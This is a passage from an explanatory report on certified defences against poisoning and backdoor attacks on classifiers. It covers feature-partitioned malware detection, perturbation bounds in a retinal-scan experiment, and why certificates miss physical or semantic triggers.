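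For malware, dividing the features among the models, much as TextGuard divides words, was a better compromise than dividing the files. It let through 0.7% of the altered malware and still classified 76.4% of the unaltered files correctly. But it gave no answers when the image test used large patches, because each model received only a few pixels.

Every joint certificate depends on the list of allowed alterations. In the experiment with retinal scans, *Abstract Gradient Training* found that allowing input changes of just ε = 0.009 reduced certified accuracy on altered inputs below 50%, even without poisoned training data. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) states that certificates for small changes do not cover triggers that are physical objects or depend on the meaning of the input. A developer cannot simply allow more alterations, because some small ones should change the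 answer. For example, a horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 1 can turn it into a 7.
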